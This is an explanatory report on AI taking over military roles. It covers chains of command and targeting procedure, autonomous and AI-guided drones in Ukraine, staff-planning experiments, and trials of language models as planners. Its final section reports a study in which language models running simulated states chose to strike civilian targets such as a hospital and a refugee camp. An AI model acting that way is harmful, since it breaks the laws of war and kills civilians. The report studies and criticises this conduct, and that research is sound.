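# Replacing soldiers and officers with AI: responsibility and transparency in military command

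## What does it mean for AI to take over a military role?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to fly aircraft, search surveillance footage, propose targets and draft plans, work that soldiers, analysts and officers used to do themselves. AI here means software that learns from data and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and warns that the label covers so many systems that a criticism of one often fails to apply to another. A program that schedules fuel deliveries, for example, has little in common with a drone that picks its own target. What a machine has taken over depends on what the person it replaces used to do, which in armed forces depends on that person's place in the chain of command.

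### Command, control and staff

The chain of command runs from the head of the armed forces down to the leaders of small units. Each commander takes orders from the one above and gives orders to those below, so at every level one identifiable person holds authority and answers for the result. *Command* (2024), an Australian Defence Force manual, divides the job into five elements. Three are things a commander has: responsibility (the duty to do the job to an accepted standard, including the mission, the welfare of subordinates and lawful conduct), authority (the legal right to direct forces) and accountability (having to answer for what happens). The other two are things a commander does: make decisions, usually with incomplete information and little time, and lead, which means getting tired and frightened people to carry them out.

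Commanders routinely let subordinates or staff officers decide certain matters in their name, but the commander keeps overall responsibility and accountability. In theory, at least, a program can likewise make some of the decisions while the officer keeps the authority and still has to answer for the outcome.

Control is narrower than command. It means putting orders into effect by coordinating movements, supplies and timing, comparing incoming reports with the plan, and adjusting. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* distinguishes command, which determines what subordinate forces are to achieve, from control, which coordinates the forces to achieve it. For example, deciding to take a bridge by dawn is part of command, while keeping two battalions off the same road at the same time is part of control.

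Commanders cannot do all this alone, so they have a staff of officers who gather and analyse information, recommend courses of action, write plans and orders, and monitor the operation. Staff officers also make many routine decisions themselves, on the commander's authority. The Australian Defence Force expects them to report what they believe to be true, including bad news, and tells commanders to keep personal control of a few things, including the statement of intent and the list of questions whose answers matter most to them. It accepts that AI may replace some human functions in a headquarters, but holds that machines can never fully replace human input, because they lack intuitive and creative judgement and because an enemy can attack the networks they run on. The claim about judgement dates from January 2024 and depends on how good the software is, but the networks are vulnerable regardless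 of the software's quality.

### The targeting cycle

Much of the argument about military AI concerns targeting, the process by which a force chooses what to attack and with what. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describe the American procedure in detail. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report of June 2026, the Pentagon has revised the document since, most recently in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest that the public can read. It has six phases, which may overlap:

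1. The commander sets objectives and guidance: what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target come first, and who may approve what.
2. Analysts and targeting officers develop targets. They study the enemy as a set of systems (an air-defence network, say, with its radars, fuel and crews) and open an electronic folder on each candidate. Where the risk of misidentifying a target is high, the commander can ask intelligence agencies to check it, a step called vetting; their doubts inform the commander without binding him. Validation follows: a board checks that the target serves the objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may use force. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places.
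3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects. Their work includes the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs stipulate that no numerical estimate settles the decision by itself.
4. The commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list of targets, and the staff assign forces and issue orders.
5. Units plan the mission and attack, after confirming that the target is what the folder describes and that striking it still makes sense.
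6. Analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

Planned targets go through these phases at length. Unexpected targets go through them faster, usually within the current 24 hours, under the same general standards but often in less detail. In phase five, American forces follow a shorter sequence: find (detect a possible target), fix (locate and identify it), track (keep it in view), target (choose a weapon, check the restrictions and get a decision), engage and assess.

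Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, are relevant to AI in military roles. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to verify the target and spare civilians. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, although states have not agreed on a treaty specific to those weapons.

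### Three kinds of replacement

A machine can replace the person who acts, such as a pilot or an infantryman, without using AI. A remotely operated drone has no pilot on board, but an operator on the ground can still make every decision about the use of force. AI is involved when software flies the drone, or when it steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target after the operator has lost the radio link.

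A machine can also replace the intelligence analyst or staff officer, who analyses and plans. The usual tool is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets, plans or actions, which a human then accepts or rejects. A report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists military decisions that such systems could inform: whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what strategy to follow. These systems date back to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees; many now learn patterns from large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues explain what the systems contribute using the "OODA loop", US colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software sorts raw intelligence in the first two stages, then generates and ranks options for the human who decides.

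Replacing the person who decides is a further step. An autonomous weapon does this for one narrow but grave decision. Once a human has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It also replaces the gunner, so one machine can take over more than one role. The commander still chooses whether to launch it, where and for what purpose. Replacing the commander altogether would be a much larger step, because the software would have to set objectives and give orders to people.

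The definition of an autonomous weapon is not settled. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report that the most common definition comes from a 2023 Pentagon directive and covers systems that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), defines them as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. Neither definition mentions AI, and a gun that fires at any object approaching above a set speed could meet both. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what the term means. One reason is that autonomy comes in degrees. For example, a weapon may navigate by itself and still need a human to pick the target.

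People often describe these degrees by the human's position relative to a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only watch and stop it, and a human out of the loop has no part in it after activation. The American revision of April 2026 uses similar categories. According to NDTV, it describes current practice as "human in the loop", describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These terms suit weapons better than decision support, because a human who approves a recommendation counts as in the loop no matter how little attention she gives it.

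### One strike under three arrangements

Suppose a brigade suspects that there is an enemy command post in a farmhouse. Radio signals come from the building, two military vehicles are parked under the trees, and laundry hangs in the yard, so a family may still live there. The case and its numbers are imaginary, but the steps are those of the American sequence.

| Step | All human | AI recommends | AI selects and attacks |
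|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A signals analyst notices the radio traffic and asks a colleague to look at the drone footage. | Software combines radio, drone and satellite data and flags 40 suspicious sites. | The commander has approved an area, a two-hour period and a profile of a command post. The weapon searches the area. |
| Fix | The colleague sees the vehicles and the washing, and reports both. | The software gives the farmhouse a score of 87%. An analyst checks the images on the screen, which show the vehicles but not the yard. | The weapon's sensors match the vehicles and signals to the profile. No human sees the farmhouse. |
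| Track | A drone crew watches the house and counts the people who come and go. | Software follows the vehicles and alerts the staff if they leave. | The weapon keeps the building in view. |
| Target | A targeting officer, a weapons specialist and a lawyer brief the commander, who questions them and decides. | The software proposes a weapon and estimates civilian harm. The commander sees the five highest-ranking sites and approves the farmhouse. | The weapon selects the farmhouse. The commander does not know this. |
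| Engage | A pilot looks at the yard once more and can still call off the attack. | A gun crew fires at the coordinates it has received. | The weapon attacks. |
| Assess | Analysts study the damage and compare it with the forecast. | Software compares images from before and after, and an analyst signs the report. | The commander learns which building the weapon hit, if its last images arrive. |

With the autonomous weapon, the commander still decides the area, the period and the profile, and he may set these limits tightly or loosely. But he does not know the particular attack. Anews describes this as a general feature of such weapons, whose operators may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

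The middle arrangement is harder to judge. The commander makes the final choice and could refuse, but by then he no longer sees 35 of the 40 sites, or the washing. Developers chose the data used to train the software to recognize a command post, and somebody decided that the screen would show five sites and a score. None of these people ordered the strike, but with different settings the commander might have seen a different list and picked a different building.

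*AI Enabled Decisions*, a 2022 article in E-International Relations, argues that decisions are the outputs of a process, so software used in that process shapes the decision even when a human has the last word. It compares this to a recipe, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dinner before anyone eats it. Its military example is the "decision point", a moment in an operation when planners expect the commander to have to make a choice. The staff list these moments in advance, along with the events that should trigger each choice and the available courses of action. The article notes that it is hard to recognise when an operation has reached a decision point, because so many reports arrive and the enemy tries to deceive. If software does the recognising, it affects both when the commander faces a choice and what he sees when he does.

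One objection is that influencing a decision is not enough to show that a machine has replaced the person who makes it. Hepworth and colleagues note that a system which only displays the situation may influence a commander's decision, but so may every piece of information a human assesses. That seems right, since in the all-human version the imagery analyst could also have left out the washing without the commander knowing. The two arrangements still differ, because the commander can ask an analyst how sure she is and what else she saw, whereas software can answer only what its designers have equipped it to answer, and he has to think of asking. It is a separate question whether his approval then amounts to meaningful human control, which requires that humans have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it.

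### Responsibility and accountability

Suppose the family was at home and died. The question of who was responsible can mean several things. Causal responsibility belongs to everyone and everything that contributed to the deaths, including the commander, the gun crew, the programmers, and the software, which can be responsible in the same sense as a storm that causes a shipwreck. Moral responsibility means that blame or praise is appropriate, and most accounts require that the person had some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what was happening. Legal responsibility is liability under the law. It can extend to people who did not act themselves, as in command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post. An analyst whose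 job is to look for civilians fails in that duty if she does not look, even if no civilians are present.

A person is accountable for a decision when they must explain it to some authority and face consequences for it, even if nobody blames them. The Australian Defence Force holds commanders accountable for what happens under them regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault. It cites the example of General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command at the time of a 2017 American raid in Yemen. A serviceman died in the raid, an aircraft was lost and, by the military's own estimate, there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. Votel told a Senate committee that he accepted responsibility for the mission because he was responsible for what his command did and did not do in the region. In stricter terms, he was accepting accountability, because his obligation came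 from his role. Sometimes all the terms apply to the same people. *War Crimes* (Behm, 2025), an essay by a former adviser on Australian command policy, calls senior commanders accountable, responsible, liable and culpable. In the Australian force, penalties for a failure of command range from removal from the post to trial before an international court.

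## Which jobs of soldiers and officers has AI taken over so far?

AI has taken over parts of many military jobs, but there is little evidence that it has taken over a whole one. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, software steers some drones through the last stage of an attack, and in a few reported cases it has also chosen the target. Ground robots carry supplies and sometimes fight in place of infantry, though people still drive most of them by remote control. In American headquarters, software sorts images and reports that analysts used to sort by hand. Officially, humans still make the decision to attack.

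### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

A drone pilot at the front usually watches live video and steers through a radio link or a fibre-optic cable (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times). Other drones fly to coordinates programmed before launch. Jamming can cut the radio link, and pilots have become prime targets, so developers on both sides added "last mile" AI. The pilot picks a target on the screen, then the software tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

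These drones are in regular use. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of earlier New York Times reporting, says that Ukrainian units had begun flying jam-resistant drones of this kind by January 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the final stage of an attack was still the only one in which either army used machine vision on a large scale in August. The pilot still chooses the target, and machine vision takes over only for the last seconds. But if the link is dead, he can no longer call off the attack, for example if a civilian walks into view.

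Nobody has published a reliable count of drones with such software, and the totals for all drones are a poor guide. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine set aside about 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026. Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Russian Molniya and Lancet drones in one autumn week, according to UA.News (*The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*). Some Molniyas carry AI, but the General Staff did not say what share.

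### Drones that choose their own targets

Two reports from the summer of 2026 describe drones that selected and attacked a target after all contact with a human had ended. One report has much better evidence than the other.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) cites Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, as its source. He said that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front around mid-2024 with a "Terminator" mode switched on. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in eastern Ukraine, and reports that the drones cut their communications link and searched for targets using onboard software. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Human-piloted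 drones later flew over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This is thin evidence for a historic first. It depends on one man, Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who said the drones were not his company's. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. The Slovenian news report *Potrjeno* (2026) adds that the drones carried no video cameras and that the Ukrainians did not explain how the software chose what to attack. Kokhanovskyy inferred the deaths from bodies that looked like those of other drone victims, but the front was full of ordinary drones, and something else could have killed these soldiers. The test may well have happened as he described it, but nobody outside Ukraine can check, and by his account it happened only once.

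The second report, by Kramer in August, has better evidence. On 6 July a small Russian Molniya drone crashed in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. They think a small computer kept it on course by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain, and that near the station, software was meant to look for an object of a type it had learned to recognise, probably a propane tank, and steer the drone into it.

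Investigators had several reasons to believe this. Molniya drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them. The drone that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. The drones contained Jetson Orins, small computers made by the American chip company Nvidia. Their contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images and the code that listed the kinds of target. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that it had made the computers.

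The account still comes mostly from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The deaths are also weaker evidence about machine targeting than the headline suggests. Humans chose the petrol station and the software had authority to pick the final target, but a navigation failure killed the three people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

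The Zaporizhzhia trial was one of several. Tom's Hardware reports that the V2U, another Russian drone with the same minicomputer, has been in combat since February 2025, and that AI-guided Molniya flights began in May 2026. Ukrainian investigators have also found the Jetson Orin in a version of the long-range Shahed drone and in a cruise missile. The computer can also handle navigation, so its presence alone does not prove that a weapon picks its own targets. Ukraine has run tests too. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told the New York Times that a fully autonomous Ukrainian system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

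### Ground robots and uncrewed aircraft

Ground robots have taken over soldiers' journeys far more often than self-targeting drones have taken over pilots' decisions, and their use is better documented. Ukraine reported 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The number rose every month up to August, according to figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Units log each mission in DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield software, and specialists from the state defence-technology body Brave1 verify it, according to UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more*. The figures come from the government, but they are based on records of individual missions.

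The robots mostly do the work of porters and drivers. The monthly totals cover only supply and evacuation, and Farr's *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026) estimates that these make up about 19 of every 20 tasks even in the units with the most robots. Evacuation is a small part of the robots' work. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports that robots carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, so stretcher-bearers and drivers still move nearly all the wounded.

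AI also plays little part in most of this, because an operator usually drives the robot from a distance. The same UA.News article describes what a National Guard regiment called the first combat mission by a ground robot with AI. The robot covered nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening, along a fixed route that soldiers had scanned with a laser beforehand. Such a trip was news in November 2026, which indicates that these machines rarely drive themselves.

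Armed ground robots have attacked and defended positions. In December 2024, in a battle near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces sent dozens of ground robots and small drones to scout, clear mines and fire machine guns. Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026) treats the battle as an important early experiment. In the summer of 2025, one robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) explains that drones overhead spotted approaching Russians and passed their positions to the robot's remote operator. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a remotely piloted robot near Lyman, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

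In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones and ground robots alone had captured a Russian position, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* (2026). A source in one Ukrainian company that specialises in such machines then told Agence France-Presse, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post, that the company had already carried out more than 100 robot attacks. Both claims come from the Ukrainian side of the war. Axe (2026), however, reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated a large robot assault in November. In the cases with published details, robots replaced infantrymen in the line of fire, but human operators further back still made the decisions, aimed and fired.

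Uncrewed combat aircraft are at an earlier stage. In 2023 the US Air Force let software fly a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is building uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, and two competing prototypes made their first flights in 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, software is meant to take over more of the sensing and coordination, while a human keeps the final decision to use force. Test flights and design goals are good evidence of what the aircraft can do in the air, but little evidence of how pilots and commanders will share decisions with them in a war.

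### Analysts and staff officers

The best-known American tool for targeting staff is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one digital map. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be military vehicles, launchers or other targets. A staff officer can open a marked object, add intelligence to it, compare the weapons within reach and pass the proposal on for approval. Much of this used to require several programs, with people copying coordinates from one to the next. Maven speeds up the steps of the targeting cycle from finding a target to matching it with a weapon.

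A much-quoted comparison suggests how much labour AI can save in targeting. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the work of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The Corps developed its methods in exercises, in which nobody was trying to destroy its headquarters or jam its networks. The comparison also leaves out the people elsewhere who run the sensors, maintain the software and correct its mistakes. No army has cut its staff by a comparable amount on the basis of this result, so the ratio of one to a hundred is best read as an estimate of what a well-practised unit can do under good conditions.

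In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve that pace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that, with AI, American forces used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. If both figures are right, about half the strikes fell on the first day.

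A sworn statement by a named official is stronger evidence than a developer's claim, but neither figure separates the targets that software found from those that analysts had listed before the war. Planners can prepare target folders on fixed sites, such as air bases, long in advance. The figures also measure only speed, not what the strikes hit, and one strike in the same war hit a school in the town of Minab.

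General Votel, the former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that in his campaigns against terrorist groups, his command collected far more information than its analysts could process, and much of it went unused. By his account, AI partly does work that nobody did before, so it can change a headquarters a great deal without removing any analysts.

Jensen and Strohmeyer want to go further and shrink the staff itself. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the American staff system still follows a model from Napoleon's time and is too slow for modern war. Large headquarters are also easy to find and attack, and China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles. They propose small staffs built around AI agents,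 programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents would combine intelligence, update threat assessments and recommend actions. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect this to cut decision time from days to minutes.

The CSIS report compares three designs for such a staff, Networked, Relational and Adaptive, and rates the Adaptive one the most effective and resilient. In all three, officers still manage the agents, check their recommendations and take over if the networks fail. The last duty is a problem for the proposal, because officers can take over only if they can still do the work without the software, and a small staff that rarely plans by hand will get little practice. The Pentagon's AI office supported the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the armed forces. Both had an interest in the conclusion, though that does not refute the argument.

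The report proposes a reorganisation and does not describe cuts already made. The US armed forces have cut senior posts for other reasons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of at least a fifth of active-duty four-star posts, saying that redundant layers of command needed to go. There is no publicly documented case of a headquarters abolishing named posts and giving their work to software, which would be firm evidence that AI had replaced staff officers.

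### What officials say about the decision itself

American officials have repeatedly promised that humans will make the final decision to strike. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the process of attack and AI that controls it. As in the farmhouse example, this distinction is harder to draw once software has narrowed the list of targets. The same problem arises with Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs, which proposed people and buildings to attack in Gaza. The Israeli military says that such programs only assist its analysts and that the analysts must check each target independently.

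Sources differ on how much Ukraine's ban on AI in attacks covers. At the event where Kokhanovskyy described the "Terminator" test, Ukrainian officials said that their country prohibits AI in the final step of an attack, because human operators reduce the risk of killing civilians or their own troops. *Potrjeno* says the ban applies to attacks against human targets, whereas *Small Wars Journal* says it applies to the final stage of any interception. The wider ban would be hard to reconcile with last-mile guidance or with Fedorov's tests in Crimea. The narrower ban would allow both to some extent, although even a fuel depot usually has people working in it.

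China and Russia have made fewer statements that can be checked. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover other weapons. In United Nations talks, Russian diplomats have accepted the principle of human control while insisting that each state should decide what form it takes. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace humans, and gave the example of a weapon that fires whenever it detects movement. He did not name a specific system, and the United States competes with all four countries. For Russia, at least, the drones in Zaporizhzhia are better evidence than any of these statements.

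### Pressures towards replacement

Jamming is the most immediate reason to let a weapon choose its own targets, because a drone that needs no signal can keep working when signals are blocked. Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov* gives an example from Kyiv in December 2026. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said that the city's defenders had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, and that Russia had responded with self-guided drones that struck essentially "at random". Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, relays his explanation that after jamming, one program keeps such a drone searching for a target until the fuel runs out, while another makes it hit whatever is there.

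Drones killed at least five people in Kyiv on 3 December, four of them at a shopping centre, though nobody has shown that software selected either building. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites the analyst Rob Lee, who confirms that Russia uses AI-equipped drones against Kyiv but says their target recognition still makes many errors. Jamming thus protects the intended target but may move the danger to its neighbours. The attacker has a reason to accept these errors, since the alternative is a weapon that does not arrive.

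A shortage of soldiers matters most on the ground. Ukraine is fighting a larger country, and Livingstone (2026) writes in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold its front line. Remote control solves only part of the problem, because every robot or drone still needs an operator while it moves. Software that drives the robot or completes the attack lets one person handle more machines and makes the loss of a trained pilot less damaging.

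The machines are also cheap. The robot that held the intersection cost between $10,000 and $30,000, Jetson Orin computers start at $249, and Ukraine's budget works out at roughly 3,300 euros per drone. At these prices an army can afford to lose most of the machines it sends, and adding a computer that recognises targets costs less than training another pilot.

Saving lives is another reason to replace soldiers with machines, and the one governments most like to give. Zelensky said, in remarks quoted by 404 Media, that robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times by going into dangerous areas instead of soldiers. He is counting every mission as a life saved, which cannot be right because most soldiers who carry supplies forward come back. Even a smaller number would be a strong argument for using robots to deliver ammunition. Saving lives is a weaker argument for letting software choose targets,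 because remote operators are already out of the line of fire, although drone pilots near the front are still in danger.

The pressure to act quickly is greater in headquarters than in the trenches. Once software can propose targets faster than officers can examine them, human approval becomes the slowest step, and a commander who fears that the enemy will fire first has a reason to shorten it. Small Wars Journal warns that American commanders may come to see removing the human as a practical necessity long before the formal rules change.

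## Can an AI system do a commander's work?

Software can already draft some military plans faster than officers can, and in one American experiment the best program also drafted better ones. Decisions about using force are harder for it. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change their answers about war when they are given a deadline, when a sentence is added, or when the same question is asked again.

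To do a commander's job, an AI system would have to produce plans that work, choose targets lawfully, and behave in ways its own side can predict, even when an enemy is trying to deceive the system. Someone would also have to answer for the outcome. Researchers have tested planning, lawfulness and conduct against an opponent, mostly in separate experiments, but no experiment can settle who answers for the outcome.

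### Planning against the clock

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They compared planning software with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that software had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

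In DASH-2, humans and software wrote courses of action, which are detailed plans for striking given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the human rate. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather.

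The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as the humans after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70% of its recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. No staff could check 100 plans a minute for the wrong sensor, so officers would have to either trust the software or check only a few of its plans.

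DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, produced the most favourable result for AI, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account. Seven software teams, six from companies and one from the Air Force, worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The programs took less than a minute to produce plans, and 97% of the best program's plans were workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable.

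These figures compare the best of seven programs with typical human performance, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the problems were also deliberately unfamiliar. People trained mainly for air operations had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a disabled navy ship. One of the participants had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

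Humans and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including data on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the humans often forgot or misremembered parts of it, whereas the best programs retained everything. But the company behind the winning program had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form the program could use, and the one-minute figure does not include that work.

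Stress and unfamiliar problems were a fair part of the test, since both are common in war. The briefing was less realistic because it gave accurate figures for the enemy's missiles, whereas a real staff has to work out which of its reports are wrong. Ohlund also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

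The Air Force has since linked several steps by running programs from different companies in sequence. In May 2026, one program identified what was on the battlefield, another matched it with available forces, and a third generated options. A captain who took part said his team could finish five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Ohlund reported early signs of faster decisions but did not give error rates.

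Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later DASH experiment, also has no figures comparing humans with machines. In it, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to those a commander faces. In DASH-3, the briefing already contained the commander's intent, so the software only had to find ways of achieving it. Ohlund compares the software to a good staff officer who prepares options for a general.

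### Language models on the staff

Language models did less well in trials at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report that the models were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about real geography and at retaining information beyond their context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Military planning depends on all three, because a staff must know how much fuel a division will burn, which bridges can carry its tanks and what the commander ruled out last week. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the models are not yet a sound basis for staffs built around AI agents, such as those Jensen and Strohmeyer propose.

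The War College results seem to conflict with DASH-3, where programs took account of fuel, timing and routes. This is probably because the Air Force tested software that developers had built for the task and supplied with prepared data, while the War College tested general-purpose language models. An army can also give a language model a calculator and a map program. The War College results are therefore good evidence against relying on a chatbot alone, but weaker evidence against planning software in general.

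Wilcox and Metcalf also describe two exercises from July 2025 with Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. In one, a wargame about the Pacific, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw about 30 minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

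In the other exercise, Army strategists in training drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The lead facilitator noticed that the students had left out Taiwan. Donovan's output didn't mention Taiwan either, and neither the scenario nor the students' papers had included it. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI's design prevents it from reasoning abductively, that is, from forming a plausible explanation or possibility without a precedent to copy.

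The exercise cannot support a claim that broad. The human students also missed Taiwan. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and one model's omission in one game is weak evidence of what later models can do. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and accept that the technology has since advanced. The Pacific game is more informative because it shows how a bad first draft can spoil the work of people who can see that it is bad.

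### Choosing targets

A workable plan can still be a war crime. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models would attack civilian targets in a simulated air conflict. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six unnamed states, all run by the same model. On each turn, a state could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

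Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Google's Gemini 2.5 in 17%. Llama averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. The region made no significant difference to these figures.

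Six states taking three actions a turn for 14 turns could take 252 actions, so civilian strikes made up less than 1.5% of the possible total even for Llama. That rate would be appalling for an officer, though it is low for a text generator. Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from a strike on each dual-use or civilian target, based on a few historical attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test might miss some of the danger.

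The design probably increased the number of strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that the simulation may have encouraged aggression because half the options were strikes, and there were no human players for comparison. The simulation also lacked the safeguards of a real targeting process, such as a no-strike list. The results are a reason to keep those safeguards, but they cannot be used to predict how often a military system would propose a crime.

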